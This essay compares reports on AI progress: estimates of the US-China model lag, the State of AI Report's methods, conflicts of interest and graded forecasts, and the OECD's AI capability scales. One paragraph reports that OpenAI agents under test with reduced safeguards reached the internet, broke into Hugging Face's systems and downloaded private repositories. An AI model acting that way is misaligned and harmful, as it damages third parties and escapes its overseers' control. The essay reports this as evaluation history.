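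The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a shorter lag in 2026. According to NDTV, the institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had estimated a lag of six to ten months.

In the 2026 edition's data, the top US Arena rating rose from 1,405 to 1,503 in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point lead equals about five months of progress.

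| Source | Models compared | Measure | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, converted to months | Top US and Chinese models, March 2026 | Arena votes | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best US and Chinese models since 2023 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | Its own suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
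| UK institute, reported by NDTV | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, 2026 | Its own study | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |

The last row compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, regardless of country. This gap differs from the one between US and Chinese models because companies in either country can release open models or keep their best ones closed. Writers often treat the two gaps as the same because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

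### Why the estimates differ

The US and UK government institutes both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and got different lags, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Their tests probably differ in content. An average also depends on how much weight it gives each skill, and Chinese models are further behind in some skills than in others. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that the overall lead has changed hands since early 2025 but that the US advantage in coding agents is large and does not appear to be closing. If so, a test suite with many agent tasks would show a longer lag than one made up of exam questions.

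Some of the disagreement may come from how familiar the questions are. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may generalise less well to tasks they have not seen. If so, they would do relatively well on public benchmarks and worse on private or new ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 discusses Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in mid-2026. Its benchmark results suggested that it had caught up with US models launched one to seven weeks earlier, but the writer doubts that the benchmarks measure what matters.

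The measured lag also depends on timing, because a country's lag is shortest on the day it releases a strong model and grows until it releases the next one. An evaluation at release therefore usually gives a shorter lag than an average over the whole year.

Finally, the number of months depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Epoch AI reports that its index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without that kind of training improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points is worth about seven months at the faster speed and 16 months at the slower one. The lag in months can therefore shrink even when the score gap hasn't changed. The conversion is also inexact. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, which would take seven months to cover at the frontier's usual pace.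 Both figures can be right if the frontier rose faster than its trend in early 2026, or in large jumps.

### Small or closed?

The argument for the Index's conclusion is that ordinary users would hardly notice the difference between the best US and Chinese models. They prefer the best US model in about 56% of decisive votes. In January 2024 the share was roughly 64%, if the top Chinese model then had a rating of about 1,100 to 1,200. Chinese models also came within a few points of US models on MMLU-Pro and function calling, and the known biases of the Arena in 2025 mostly favoured US companies. For someone choosing a chatbot, price may well matter more than a lead of this size.

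The Index's own series shows the US lead growing during the year in which the gap is supposed to have closed. Every estimate of the gap in months still puts the United States ahead. When progress is fast, a lag of several months can be a large difference in capability. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30% as long as the leader's (2^(−7/4) ≈ 0.30).

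The evidence for doubting the Index's claim is stronger because it comes from several kinds of test, whereas the claim depends on one kind of vote. The Arena ratings support only the conclusion that people comparing single answers slightly prefer the best US model to the best Chinese one. The ratings can't show that Chinese developers have caught up on difficult work, and the benchmark comparisons suggest that these developers were still about half a year behind in spring 2026.

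## The State of AI Report and its graded predictions

Six months after the AI Index declared the gap between US and Chinese models "effectively closed", Benaich described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The models had changed between the two reports, but their methods also differ. The AI Index team collects scores for a list of benchmarks, while Benaich selects the year's most important developments and interprets them. He also ends each edition with forecasts for the next twelve months and grades them a year later, which none of the other four reports does.

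The State of AI Report is a free slide deck that anyone may reuse with attribution. Its length has ranged from 114 pages in 2022 to 313 in 2025, according to Air Street Capital, Benaich's firm. The 2026 edition has 244 pages, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026).

Benaich wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor. Hogarth stepped back from the report in 2023, when the UK government seconded him to chair its Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Benaich's *Welcome to State of AI Report 2023* (2023). The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute, which now publishes the Frontier AI Trends Report.

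### How an edition is made

The report's first two editions came out in June, and those since 2020 have come out every October. Each edition covers roughly the twelve months since the last one. Much of the work happens in the summer. For the 2026 edition, Air Street Capital advertised for a research assistant to work about 30 days between July and September for up to $3,000. The job included researching developments, building charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating the outside review.

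Benaich (2025) introduces three collaborators on the opening slides of *2025年人工智能现状报告*: a graduate student in computing, a technology policy fellow at Stanford and the founder of a project that tracks the AI industry. In 2023, all three of his co-authors worked for Air Street, two of them as venture fellows.

The 2023 slides from Air Street Capital list 25 outside reviewers who read the draft, many of them senior people in the industry that the report describes. One was Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its leaderboard is described in the 2023 edition as one of the current standards. Two others were Alex Kendall, who runs the self-driving company Wayve, and Marc Tuscher, who co-founded the robotics company Sereact. Benaich now lists both companies among his investments. Such reviewers can catch technical errors, but they are less likely to object that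 the report is too kind to the industry.

Benaich writes that revisions to the 2026 edition continued "right up to the last minute". This keeps the report current. Its scorecard, for example, cites a United Nations Security Council meeting of 23 September, 15 days before publication. But the reviewers may not have seen some of the final changes.

### Papers, charts and incidents

The editors choose material by judgement. Benaich (2024) calls *State of AI Report 2024* a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen", and in the 2025 slides the editors promise the most "significant and thought-provoking work". Neither phrase gives readers a way to check whether the editors left out something important. The AI Index's overview chart at least repeats some benchmarks from year to year.

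This freedom lets the report record things that have no score. A 2023 slide notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about the model's size, data or training method. Another presents both sides of a dispute about whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. Stanford researchers had found that more than 92% of the sudden gains reported on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for partial improvement.

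In the most striking example from the 2026 edition, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Benaich's summary, they ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private repositories. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after being given impossible tasks by mistake. Scores on hacking benchmarks such as Cybench don't show that agents might do this outside the test.

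The disadvantage of selecting material afresh each year is that the measures keep changing. The table compares the 2023 slides with Benaich's published summaries of the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | Yes | Named in a forecast | Yes | Arena |
| HELM, a set of 42 test scenarios | Yes | No | No | Stanford |
| Exams written for people | Yes | No | No | OpenAI |
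| Mathematical Olympiad medals | No | Yes | No | OpenAI and Google |
| AI capability per dollar | No | Yes | In another form | Epoch AI in 2026 |
| Intelligence Index | No | Publisher named in a forecast | Yes | Artificial Analysis |
| Open mathematical problems solved | No | No | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Share of AI research led by Claude | No | No | Yes | Anthropic |

Only the Arena appears in all three columns, and in 2025 it appears only as an example of a leaderboard that a Chinese lab might top. The 2026 edition does chart how close models have come to the maximum scores on the benchmarks featured a year earlier. That chart is the closest thing to a continuing series in the summary.

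The 2023 State of AI Report has a slide that lists GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, the test for new lawyers in much of the United States, as 90% and GPT-3.5's as 10%. In OpenAI's technical report, these figures are percentiles. GPT-4 earned 298 of 400 points, which was better than about 90% of human candidates, and GPT-3.5 earned 213. The models therefore got about 75% and 53% of the points, so GPT-3.5 did much better than the slide suggests.

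The cost figures are also hard to compare across editions. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) says that capability per dollar doubles every 3.4 months for Google and every 5.8 months for OpenAI. In 2026 Benaich uses an Epoch AI estimate that the cheapest way of reaching a fixed benchmark score has become 47% cheaper each quarter since 2023. Converted to yearly rates, the three figures are:

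| Published figure | Calculation | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google, doubling every 3.4 months (2025) | 2^(12/3.4) | About 12-fold |
| OpenAI, doubling every 5.8 months (2025) | 2^(12/5.8) | About 4-fold |
| Cheapest model, 47% cheaper each quarter (2026) | 1 / 0.53⁴ | About 13-fold |

The earlier figures are for individual companies, while Epoch AI uses the cheapest model from any company across five benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show that prices began to fall faster in 2026.

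Benaich takes the rankings behind the 2026 edition's main claim from other sources. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, ranks Anthropic first, while the Arena's voters rank Google first. Benaich presents the two lists side by side, which is fair because they measure different things, and adds that the order holds "for now". However, the rankings' problems, such as private testing on the Arena, also affect the report.

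Benaich also sometimes relies on his own impressions. The 2023 edition warned that "vibes" would not be enough to evaluate the best models. In the 2026 launch essay, he writes that in his experience Claude Opus 4.6 was a good model, Opus 5 a step back and Opus 5.5 good again. An experienced user's opinion has some value, but readers can't tell from it how large the step back was.

### One storyline a year

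Each edition has a main story. In 2023 it was the dominance of GPT-4. *State of AI Report 2024* described leading models becoming more alike, until OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do better by using more computing power while answering. In *State of AI Report 2025*, Benaich (2025) called 2025 "the year reasoning got real", because models now worked through more steps and checked their answers. The 2026 edition focuses on the race between three labs and on agents that do useful work but sometimes cause serious damage.

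These stories help readers remember what changed, and the 2025 story has held up well. Its main limitation, which Benaich also gave, is that the new training methods suited mathematics and programming because software can often check the answers, but no such check exists for open-ended judgements.

A change in the report's emphasis can look like a change in the field, as its treatment of China shows. In 2025, Air Street Press put the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi within a few points of OpenAI on reasoning and coding, and called China "a credible and popular #2". A year later, the headline named only three American labs. Yet other parts of the 2026 edition describe strong Chinese models. Kimi K3 reached first place on the Arena's web development board in July, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on commercial services blocked its requests.

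Chinese labs may have fallen further behind, or Benaich may have switched from asking which labs are near the lead to asking which lab is first. His summary doesn't estimate the lag, so readers can't tell which. If Chinese models were consistently four to eight months behind, as most of the estimates in the previous section suggest, both headlines could be accurate.

Readers who want to know what an older edition claimed should also use the original slides, because some of the website's newly written summaries of past editions are more careful than the slides were. A 2023 slide reported that small models trained on specialised data "can rival models which are 50x larger". The current summary, *State of AI Report 2023*, gives a better reading of the evidence, saying that the examples showed the value of specialisation but did not make small models equal to large ones in general.

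### An investor as editor

*About the State of AI* describes the State of AI Report as independent because, the publisher says, no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. But the editor has a financial interest in AI through Air Street Capital, which invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time in companies built around the technology. The firm's holdings are likely to be worth more if investors and customers believe that AI is advancing quickly. The firm has also published essays arguing that AI is not a bubble like the dot-com boom and that progress has not hit a "scaling wall".

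The 2026 launch essay gives a concrete example. Benaich argues that robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment", a comparison with the language model of 2019 that came before the field's big commercial successes. He writes that he sees this through his investments in companies like Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey. He then describes three systems, two of which come from companies on that list:

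| System | Developer | Result in the essay | Does Benaich invest in the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Skild | 66% on the company's own measure of unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for a simpler system | Not listed |
| GAIA-4 | Wayve | Turns recorded drives into simulations that respond to an AI driver | Yes |
| Odyssey-3 | Odyssey | Robot arms learn from tens of hours of demonstrations | Yes |

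The disclosure is clear, so readers can discount the praise. But nobody outside the team can tell which rival systems Benaich considered and left out. The only success rates in this part of the essay come from a developer's tests of its own robot.

Earlier disclosures were less specific. A slide near the end of the 2023 deck says that the authors invest in or advise some of the companies whose work they cite, and links to the firm's portfolio, which readers had to compare with the slides themselves. The 2025 launch essay praises a protein model from the biotechnology company Profluent without mentioning an investment, while the 2026 essay calls Profluent "my portfolio company". Even in 2026 the disclosure covers only shareholdings. The essay discusses the chipmaker NVIDIA at some length but does not mention Air Street's partnership with the company to support British AI, which Air Street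 Press had promoted in its newsletter.

*The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Benaich acknowledges "unspecified conflicts of interest" in the 2025 edition. Dubach (2025), in *The State of AI Report 2025*, writes that a report by a venture capitalist "obviously comes with a lot of bias". He objects to the report's claim that 95% of professionals use AI at work or home. The figure comes from an open survey of about 1,200 people whom Air Street describes as AI practitioners, and anyone who answers such a survey probably uses AI already. Benaich's website now says that the respondents were highly educated, concentrated in certain places and not representative of the general population.

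Dubach still praises the deck's review of the year's research. There is also a good case for an editor who invests in the industry, because someone who meets founders every week learns which methods companies are using and which have failed, and much of this is never published. Benaich also includes evidence that is awkward for investors. The 2025 edition warned that announced data-centre capacity is not operating capacity, and the 2026 essay says that nobody has yet demonstrated AI that keeps improving itself without human help.

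Benaich's optimism is easiest to see where he goes beyond the data. The 2026 essay compares young companies built around AI with others that added it to existing software. At the 75th percentile, the AI companies' revenue grew by 256% in a year and the others' by 90%. He correctly notes that this does not show AI causes faster growth, but adds that he suspects it does.

### The published record

The State of AI Report had made 78 forecasts by October 2026 and graded 69 of them. It grades a forecast as a hit if it came true, a miss if it did not, and a partial if the direction was right but a specific condition failed, for example because the event was too small or a different company was responsible.

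The State of AI Report grades each year's predictions in its next edition, and the table gives the results. The last column counts a partly correct prediction as half a hit.

| Forecasts from | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
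| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Only 18 of the 69 forecasts fall under research, the category closest to technical progress. Ten were hits, three were partial hits and five were misses, which gives a score of 64% if partial hits count as half. In the report's own analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, industry scored 75% and investment 38%. The investment score is lower than one might expect from an investor, but it covers only four forecasts.

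The 2025 forecasts did badly mainly because they combined two events. In four of the five forecasts graded partial, the State of AI Report found evidence for only one half. For instance, Donald Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the Supreme Court did not strike it down. If each half of such a forecast has a 70% chance of coming true and the two are independent, the whole forecast has a 49% chance.

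One of these forecasts, that opposition to data centres would sway elections in 2026, could not be scored as a hit because the report grading it came out in October and the elections were in November. The State of AI Report had made the same mistake in 2023 with a forecast about an investigation connected to the 2024 US election. It graded both forecasts as partial, and its rules say that verdicts are never quietly revised.

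### A hit, a miss and a disputed grade

In October 2024 the report predicted that an open-source alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks". In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, and reported higher scores than o1's on AIME and MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems, and on SWE-bench Verified. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes this prediction as the hardest of the report's successful ones.

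This forecast can be graded as clearly correct because it specified which model to beat and how to compare the two, though it left the choice of benchmarks open. In DeepSeek's own results, o1 scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond, so a forecast that R1 would win on every benchmark would have failed.

The same edition predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find a market, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. The State of AI Report graded this a miss and called it the worst of its recent ones. It attributed the error to underestimating how much capital an exciting story can attract. The forecast was still useful because it was specific enough about the direction of investment for the figures to clearly refute it.

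The most doubtful grade concerns chips. The 2023 slides predicted that a large AI company such as OpenAI would acquire a maker of inference chips, which run models that have already been trained. The scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) uses the words "acquires or builds", with a note that the 2024 deck broadened the wording. *AI predictions for 2027* grades the prediction a hit, on the grounds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising huge sums and that large cloud companies were developing their own chips.

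None of that is an acquisition, and Google had been making its own AI chips for years before the forecast. Under the report's own rules, the prediction deserves a partial grade at most. Changing the wording also broke the rule that the original wording is "never edited after publication", though readers can learn of the change from the note on the scorecard.

Three other hits look generous:

| Forecast | What it required | Evidence on the scorecard |
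|---|---|---|
| Small image models match the record on ImageNet (2021) | 90.88% accuracy with 10 times fewer parameters | 89.53% with about 5 times fewer |
| A language model trains on far more data than DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) | 10 times as much | A reported, unconfirmed 9.3 times as much |
| An AI-generated song becomes a major hit (2023) | Top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100, or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | A song released before the forecast, and another that reached number 27 in Germany |

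If all four disputed hits became partials, the record would have 29 hits, 17 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate would fall from 48% to 42%, or from 57% to 54% with half credit for partials. Lenient grading has therefore improved the record only modestly. This recalculation is possible because the report publishes every verdict with a reason, which few other forecasters do.

### What a 48% hit rate can show

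The State of AI Report admits that grading its predictions involves judgement and that its authors do the grading themselves. It invites readers to be suspicious of partial grades, but the four cases above suggest that the predictions graded as correct need checking too. Vague wording makes checking harder. The 2018 report predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion", and a year later the authors gave this a partial grade while conceding that it was unclear how to evaluate it. An outside judge with the original text could settle many of these cases, but not one worded this vaguely.

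The difficulty of the forecasts matters as much as the grading. The State of AI Report describes most of its predictions as events that are unlikely in any given year, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. Some were much safer. At least five predicted that little would change, and these produced four hits and a partial. One of the five was that rivals would fail to weaken NVIDIA's market position, and another was that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. When NVIDIA announced that deal in September 2020, it expected completion to take about 18 months, so it was fairly safe to predict that the deal would not be complete within a year. The deal collapsed in February 2022, a more surprising outcome than the forecast required.

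Metaculus, a forecasting website, provides one outside check on how difficult the predictions were. In late 2020, its *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) asked users how many of that year's eight predictions the authors would grade as true. The median answer from 31 forecasters was four, and the authors graded five as true. The forecasters therefore gave the average prediction about an even chance, which doesn't fit the description of unlikely events. The comparison covers only one year, and users may have allowed for generous grading because they were forecasting the authors' verdicts.

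Stated probabilities would have made the record far more informative. Forecasters usually judge them with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people assess the same ten statements, five of which come true. One gives every statement a 50% chance and scores 0.25. The other gives 90% to the five that come true and 10% to the rest, and scores 0.01. The report publishes only the list of statements, so both people would have the same hit rate of 50%, even though one of them knew almost exactly what would happen.

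For the same reason, nobody can say whether 48% is a good score. If Benaich thought each forecast was more likely than not to come true, he was slightly overconfident. If he gave each one a 30% chance and published it because it was interesting, he did very well. Visitors to the website can now vote on the open forecasts, so there will at least be a crowd's estimate to compare with the next grades.

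One of those open forecasts reads, in full, "AGI 2027". The 2023 slides defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as machines that could match and then exceed human ability across all economically valuable tasks. The 2025 slides described the term as having no agreed definition and required only that machines match people, using "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. The forecast's grade could depend on which definition is used. If the next edition appears in October as usual, the authors will also have to grade the forecast before 2027 is over.

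## The OECD AI Capability Indicators and their five-level scales

The OECD has proposed a more detailed definition of AGI than those in the State of AI Report. It describes nine human abilities, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and the OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. The OECD rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale as of November 2024.

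A team at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation developed the scales over five years. The OECD also runs PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, and the team's launch post, *From PISA to AI*, gives the long-term aim as "a PISA for AI". The beta version, released on 3 June 2025, consists of written descriptions of each level and experts' ratings of the level AI has reached, so it is not yet a test like PISA.

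The OECD team based its indicators on abilities, although economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. It chose abilities because an economy has thousands of distinct tasks, and a single task often needs several abilities when AI may have only some of them.

### How the experts built the scales

The OECD worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists. For each ability, the experts developing the scale first decided what makes a task hard for AI. For language, they chose six dimensions: grasp of meaning, forms of communication such as text and speech, number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning.

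Each OECD indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding pages with Google Search, and level 5 covers all aspects of the human ability. The levels are meant to differ in kind, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't move AI up a level. Future versions may also cover things that no person can do, as opposed to human tasks that AI does faster or more accurately.

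Next, the OECD linked evidence to the levels. It preferred tests taken by both people and AI systems, but many abilities have no such test, so it also used competitions, analyses of individual systems and its own judgement. In late 2024, 25 researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the results. Some considered whether the framework was comprehensive, while others checked a scale in their own field.

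The table combines the ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* with the evidence that the OECD describes for each scale.

| Ability | Rating | Systems at that level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models | Benchmarks for about 20 types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Analysis of example systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Logic-based planning programs | Five to ten benchmarks per level, and example systems |
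| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | Three benchmarks |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Analysis of how systems work |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | 120 applications and 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | 11 benchmark tasks |
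| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots | Published research, workshops and interviews |

Vision has the most systematic evidence. Its assessment uses 120 applications from a database of more than 600, selected with a preference for those that worked reliably, and each one was rated. Half were at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The assessment also rates 32 component skills, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, based on the raters' own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers are weak evidence about the state of computer vision, but the sample of applications supports a rating of level 3 without them.

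Christian Lebiere, who alone wrote the rating for knowledge, learning and memory, based it on the kinds of information an AI system's design allows it to store, retrieve and learn, rather than on test scores. This approach can show that a model with fixed training doesn't learn while in use, but not how well the model uses what it already knows.

No benchmark comprehensively covers levels 4 and 5 of the manipulation scale, so a robot could reach those levels before any standard test showed it. Experts would have to notice the progress in some other way.

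### The language scale, level by level

The language scale runs from keyword search to abilities that few people have.

| Level | Language ability | How the system learns | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, text only | People write its rules | Keyword web search |
| 2 | Produces grammatical sentences in the best-resourced languages, with knowledge from one collection of texts | Developers retrain it, often with a new design | Parsing sentences |
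| 3 | Reliably gets meanings right, draws on several collections and shows some logic and social reasoning | Developers fine-tune it | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context and handles all forms of communication and some rare languages | It learns continuously, without a major redesign | Dialogue |
| 5 | Handles style, tone and humour, thinks critically and picks up any language from a little data | It learns throughout its life | Describing videos; structured reasoning |

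The typical tasks are only a rough guide. Dialogue is a level 4 task, yet the OECD put ChatGPT, which was built for dialogue, at level 3. A task can also change level when researchers make its benchmark harder.

The experts placed the best language models on the border between levels 2 and 3. They found that the models had wide knowledge and a command of many languages, but reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went. They rated Apple's Siri at the low end of level 2.

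The shorter description in the overview table is more favourable. It lists "advanced logical and social reasoning ability" for level 3 systems, while the full scale lists only "some forms" of it. A policymaker who read just the table would think reasoning was a strength of these models, although the experts described it as a bottleneck.

### All aspects or most aspects?

The OECD rates AI at the highest level at which it "shows robust and reliable performance". The chapters differ on how much of a level AI must cover. According to the methodology chapter, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. In the overview, the OECD requires only "most aspects" and uses this looser standard to justify rating AI at level 3 for language.

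The choice between the "all" and "most" rules can change a rating. In the invented profile below, a model has a level on each of the six language dimensions. Its rating is the lowest of the six levels under the "all" rule, and the highest level that more than half of the dimensions reach under the "most" rule.

| Dimension | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 4 | 4 |
| Forms of communication | 3 | 3 |
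| Number of languages | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Learning | 3 | 3 |
| Rating under the "all" rule | 2 | 3 |
| Rating under the "most" rule | 3 | 4 |

In the first year, the model is at level 2 under one rule and level 3 under the other. If a later edition switched rules, it could report a change when AI had made no progress, or report no change when AI had progressed.

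Readers could also misunderstand which system earned a rating. AI is at level 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in games such as chess. The OECD's overview puts language models at level 2, although the OECD chapter on the scales also describes the output of recent generative models as surprising. Other examples of level 3 creativity include winning an argument in a political debate, which AlphaZero cannot do. AI is at level 2 for problem solving because of logic-based programs, including the kind of solver that the AI Index charted in 2017. Language models were mostly at level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle.

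The OECD acknowledges that its ratings describe the general state of the art and that any single system may lack some aspects. That is reasonable for a survey of the whole field, but many readers in 2025 would have taken "AI" to mean a chatbot. For chatbots, the creativity rating was too high, and the problem-solving rating was one level above where the experts placed them.

### What a difference of one level means

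All nine ratings are 2 or 3, which the OECD describes as an indirect result of how it built the scales. It put the steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so AI was bound to end up near the middle. Each rating gives AI's position on one scale, and the distance between levels can differ from scale to scale. A 3 for vision and a 2 for social interaction don't show that AI is closer to human ability in vision, and an average of the nine ratings would have no clear meaning.

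The levels are also broad. An AI system could progress from exam questions to vaccine design without its problem-solving rating changing. Level 3 of the problem-solving scale includes questions like the word problems in standard exams. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrates AI at the midpoint of the same scale with a story about a pandemic, in which AI systems identify the outbreak, run experiments in dozens of robotic laboratories, propose a treatment and play the key part in designing a vaccine.

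The OECD accepts that the indicators are too broad for judging a particular AI application, and recommends them for spotting larger shifts in work and education. Broad levels suit that purpose, but a government that watches only the overall ratings will get no warning before a shift. Publishing the level on each dimension would help, because readers of the invented profile would see reasoning rise from 2 to 4 before they had to argue about the overall rating.

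### Ratings that were out of date at publication

Between November 2024 and the indicators' publication in June 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI released o3, both reasoning models. The experts had considered only a preview of the earlier o1 and judged it too brittle for level 3 on problem solving. The OECD left o3, R1 and the agents released in 2025 for its next edition.

The delay mattered most for problem solving. The scale describes a level 2 system as one that solves problems stated in the standard terms of fields such as mathematics, science and medicine. By late 2024, o3 had already beaten the human baseline on GPQA's science questions, which is hard to reconcile with level 1. The case for level 3 was weaker, because that level also includes judging people's intentions and making ethical decisions, and a model that scores well on an exam may be unreliable elsewhere.

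The November 2024 ratings are now two years old, and scores on hard mathematics tests such as FrontierMath have risen steeply since. Ratings for physical abilities are probably less out of date, because even the winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR-1K challenge failed most of the simulated household tasks.

The level descriptions may last as long as the OECD hopes, but the ratings go out of date as quickly as benchmark scores do. A reader who assumes the ratings last as long as the descriptions will underestimate current AI.

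### Which people does level 5 describe?

The nine OECD scales use different standards of human performance. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches "world‑class human creators", with an international bestseller as one example. The level 5 example for metacognition, which means judging one's own knowledge and thinking, is much more ordinary. An assistant has to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar", decide what counts as similar, and e-mail the file to someone.

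The level 5 standard for manipulation is a skilled person working under strict time limits. Some other scales describe abilities at level 5 that no human has. Social interaction includes "unlimited" social memory, and language includes learning any language quickly from a small amount of data.

These differences weaken level 5 as a definition of general intelligence. An AI system that matched an average adult in every respect would reach level 5 on some scales but not on creativity, because an average adult does not write bestsellers. The OECD criticises Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, a system that "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure. The OECD's definition is more concrete, but its human standard is inconsistent. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the limitations of the beta version and plans either to use one standard or to make the differences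 deliberate.

José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the metacognition scale, has since worked on a possible solution. With him, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define the level of a task by the share *p* of the world's population that could do it:

level = −log_B(*p*)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level, and the researchers estimate it separately for each ability. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and one that only one in 1,000 can do is at level 3. The level also depends on which people are measured. With the same base, a problem that 50% of university students but only 5% of the world's population can solve is at level 0.3 when measured on the students and 1.3 when measured on everyone.

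Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues take results from existing tests, including PISA, describe the people who took them, and ask a language model to estimate how the world's population would do. When they checked the method on groups whose results they knew, the best version had low errors. But the human standard for AI then depends partly on an AI model's estimates. Their results suggest that, compared with people, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in other abilities, which is a kind of comparison the OECD's ratings can't support.

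The OECD also misdescribes the Stanford report when explaining why human comparisons are needed. It claims that frameworks such as the AI Index discuss capabilities purely through benchmarks, "without any comparison to human abilities". The 2025 edition that it cites contains the overview chart of human baselines and the RE-Bench comparison of AI agents with experts. The AI Index does compare AI with people, but only where a benchmark has a human score, while the OECD's scales try to cover the full range of abilities used at work.

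### Disagreement among the experts

The OECD expects many researchers to disagree with its ratings or with how it has distributed capabilities across the levels, and it asks them to get in touch. Its own chapters show that the experts had different views. The overview puts the best language models at level 2 on metacognition, but the detailed chapter puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3", although both are older than GPT-4o.

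The experts also disagreed about when AI will stop making things up. The knowledge scale places the solution to hallucination at level 5. The language scale puts critical thinking at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD explains that the experts disagreed about how hard the problem is, and that later versions may need to make the scales consistent. It adds that the public should see from the scales that hallucination is only one of several obstacles to human-level AI.

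The second point is sensible but doesn't resolve the inconsistency. If one advance could count as level 3 on one scale and level 5 on another, the ratings depend partly on who wrote the scale. The social interaction scale has fourteen listed authors, while the manipulation and knowledge scales have one each.

The overview table gives one number per ability but doesn't show how strongly the experts agreed. A rating of 2 that nearly everyone supported should give readers more confidence than one where half the experts preferred 3. Publishing the number of experts who chose each level would show the difference.

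### The technical report and its tenth scale

In June 2025 the OECD referred readers to a technical volume that it said was released alongside the indicators. The volume is dated 14 November 2025, so readers may have had to wait five months for the full account of the method. According to the OECD, the 243-page volume covers the development of all nine scales, the response to initial feedback from computer scientists and policymakers, and a method for studying the demand for skills.

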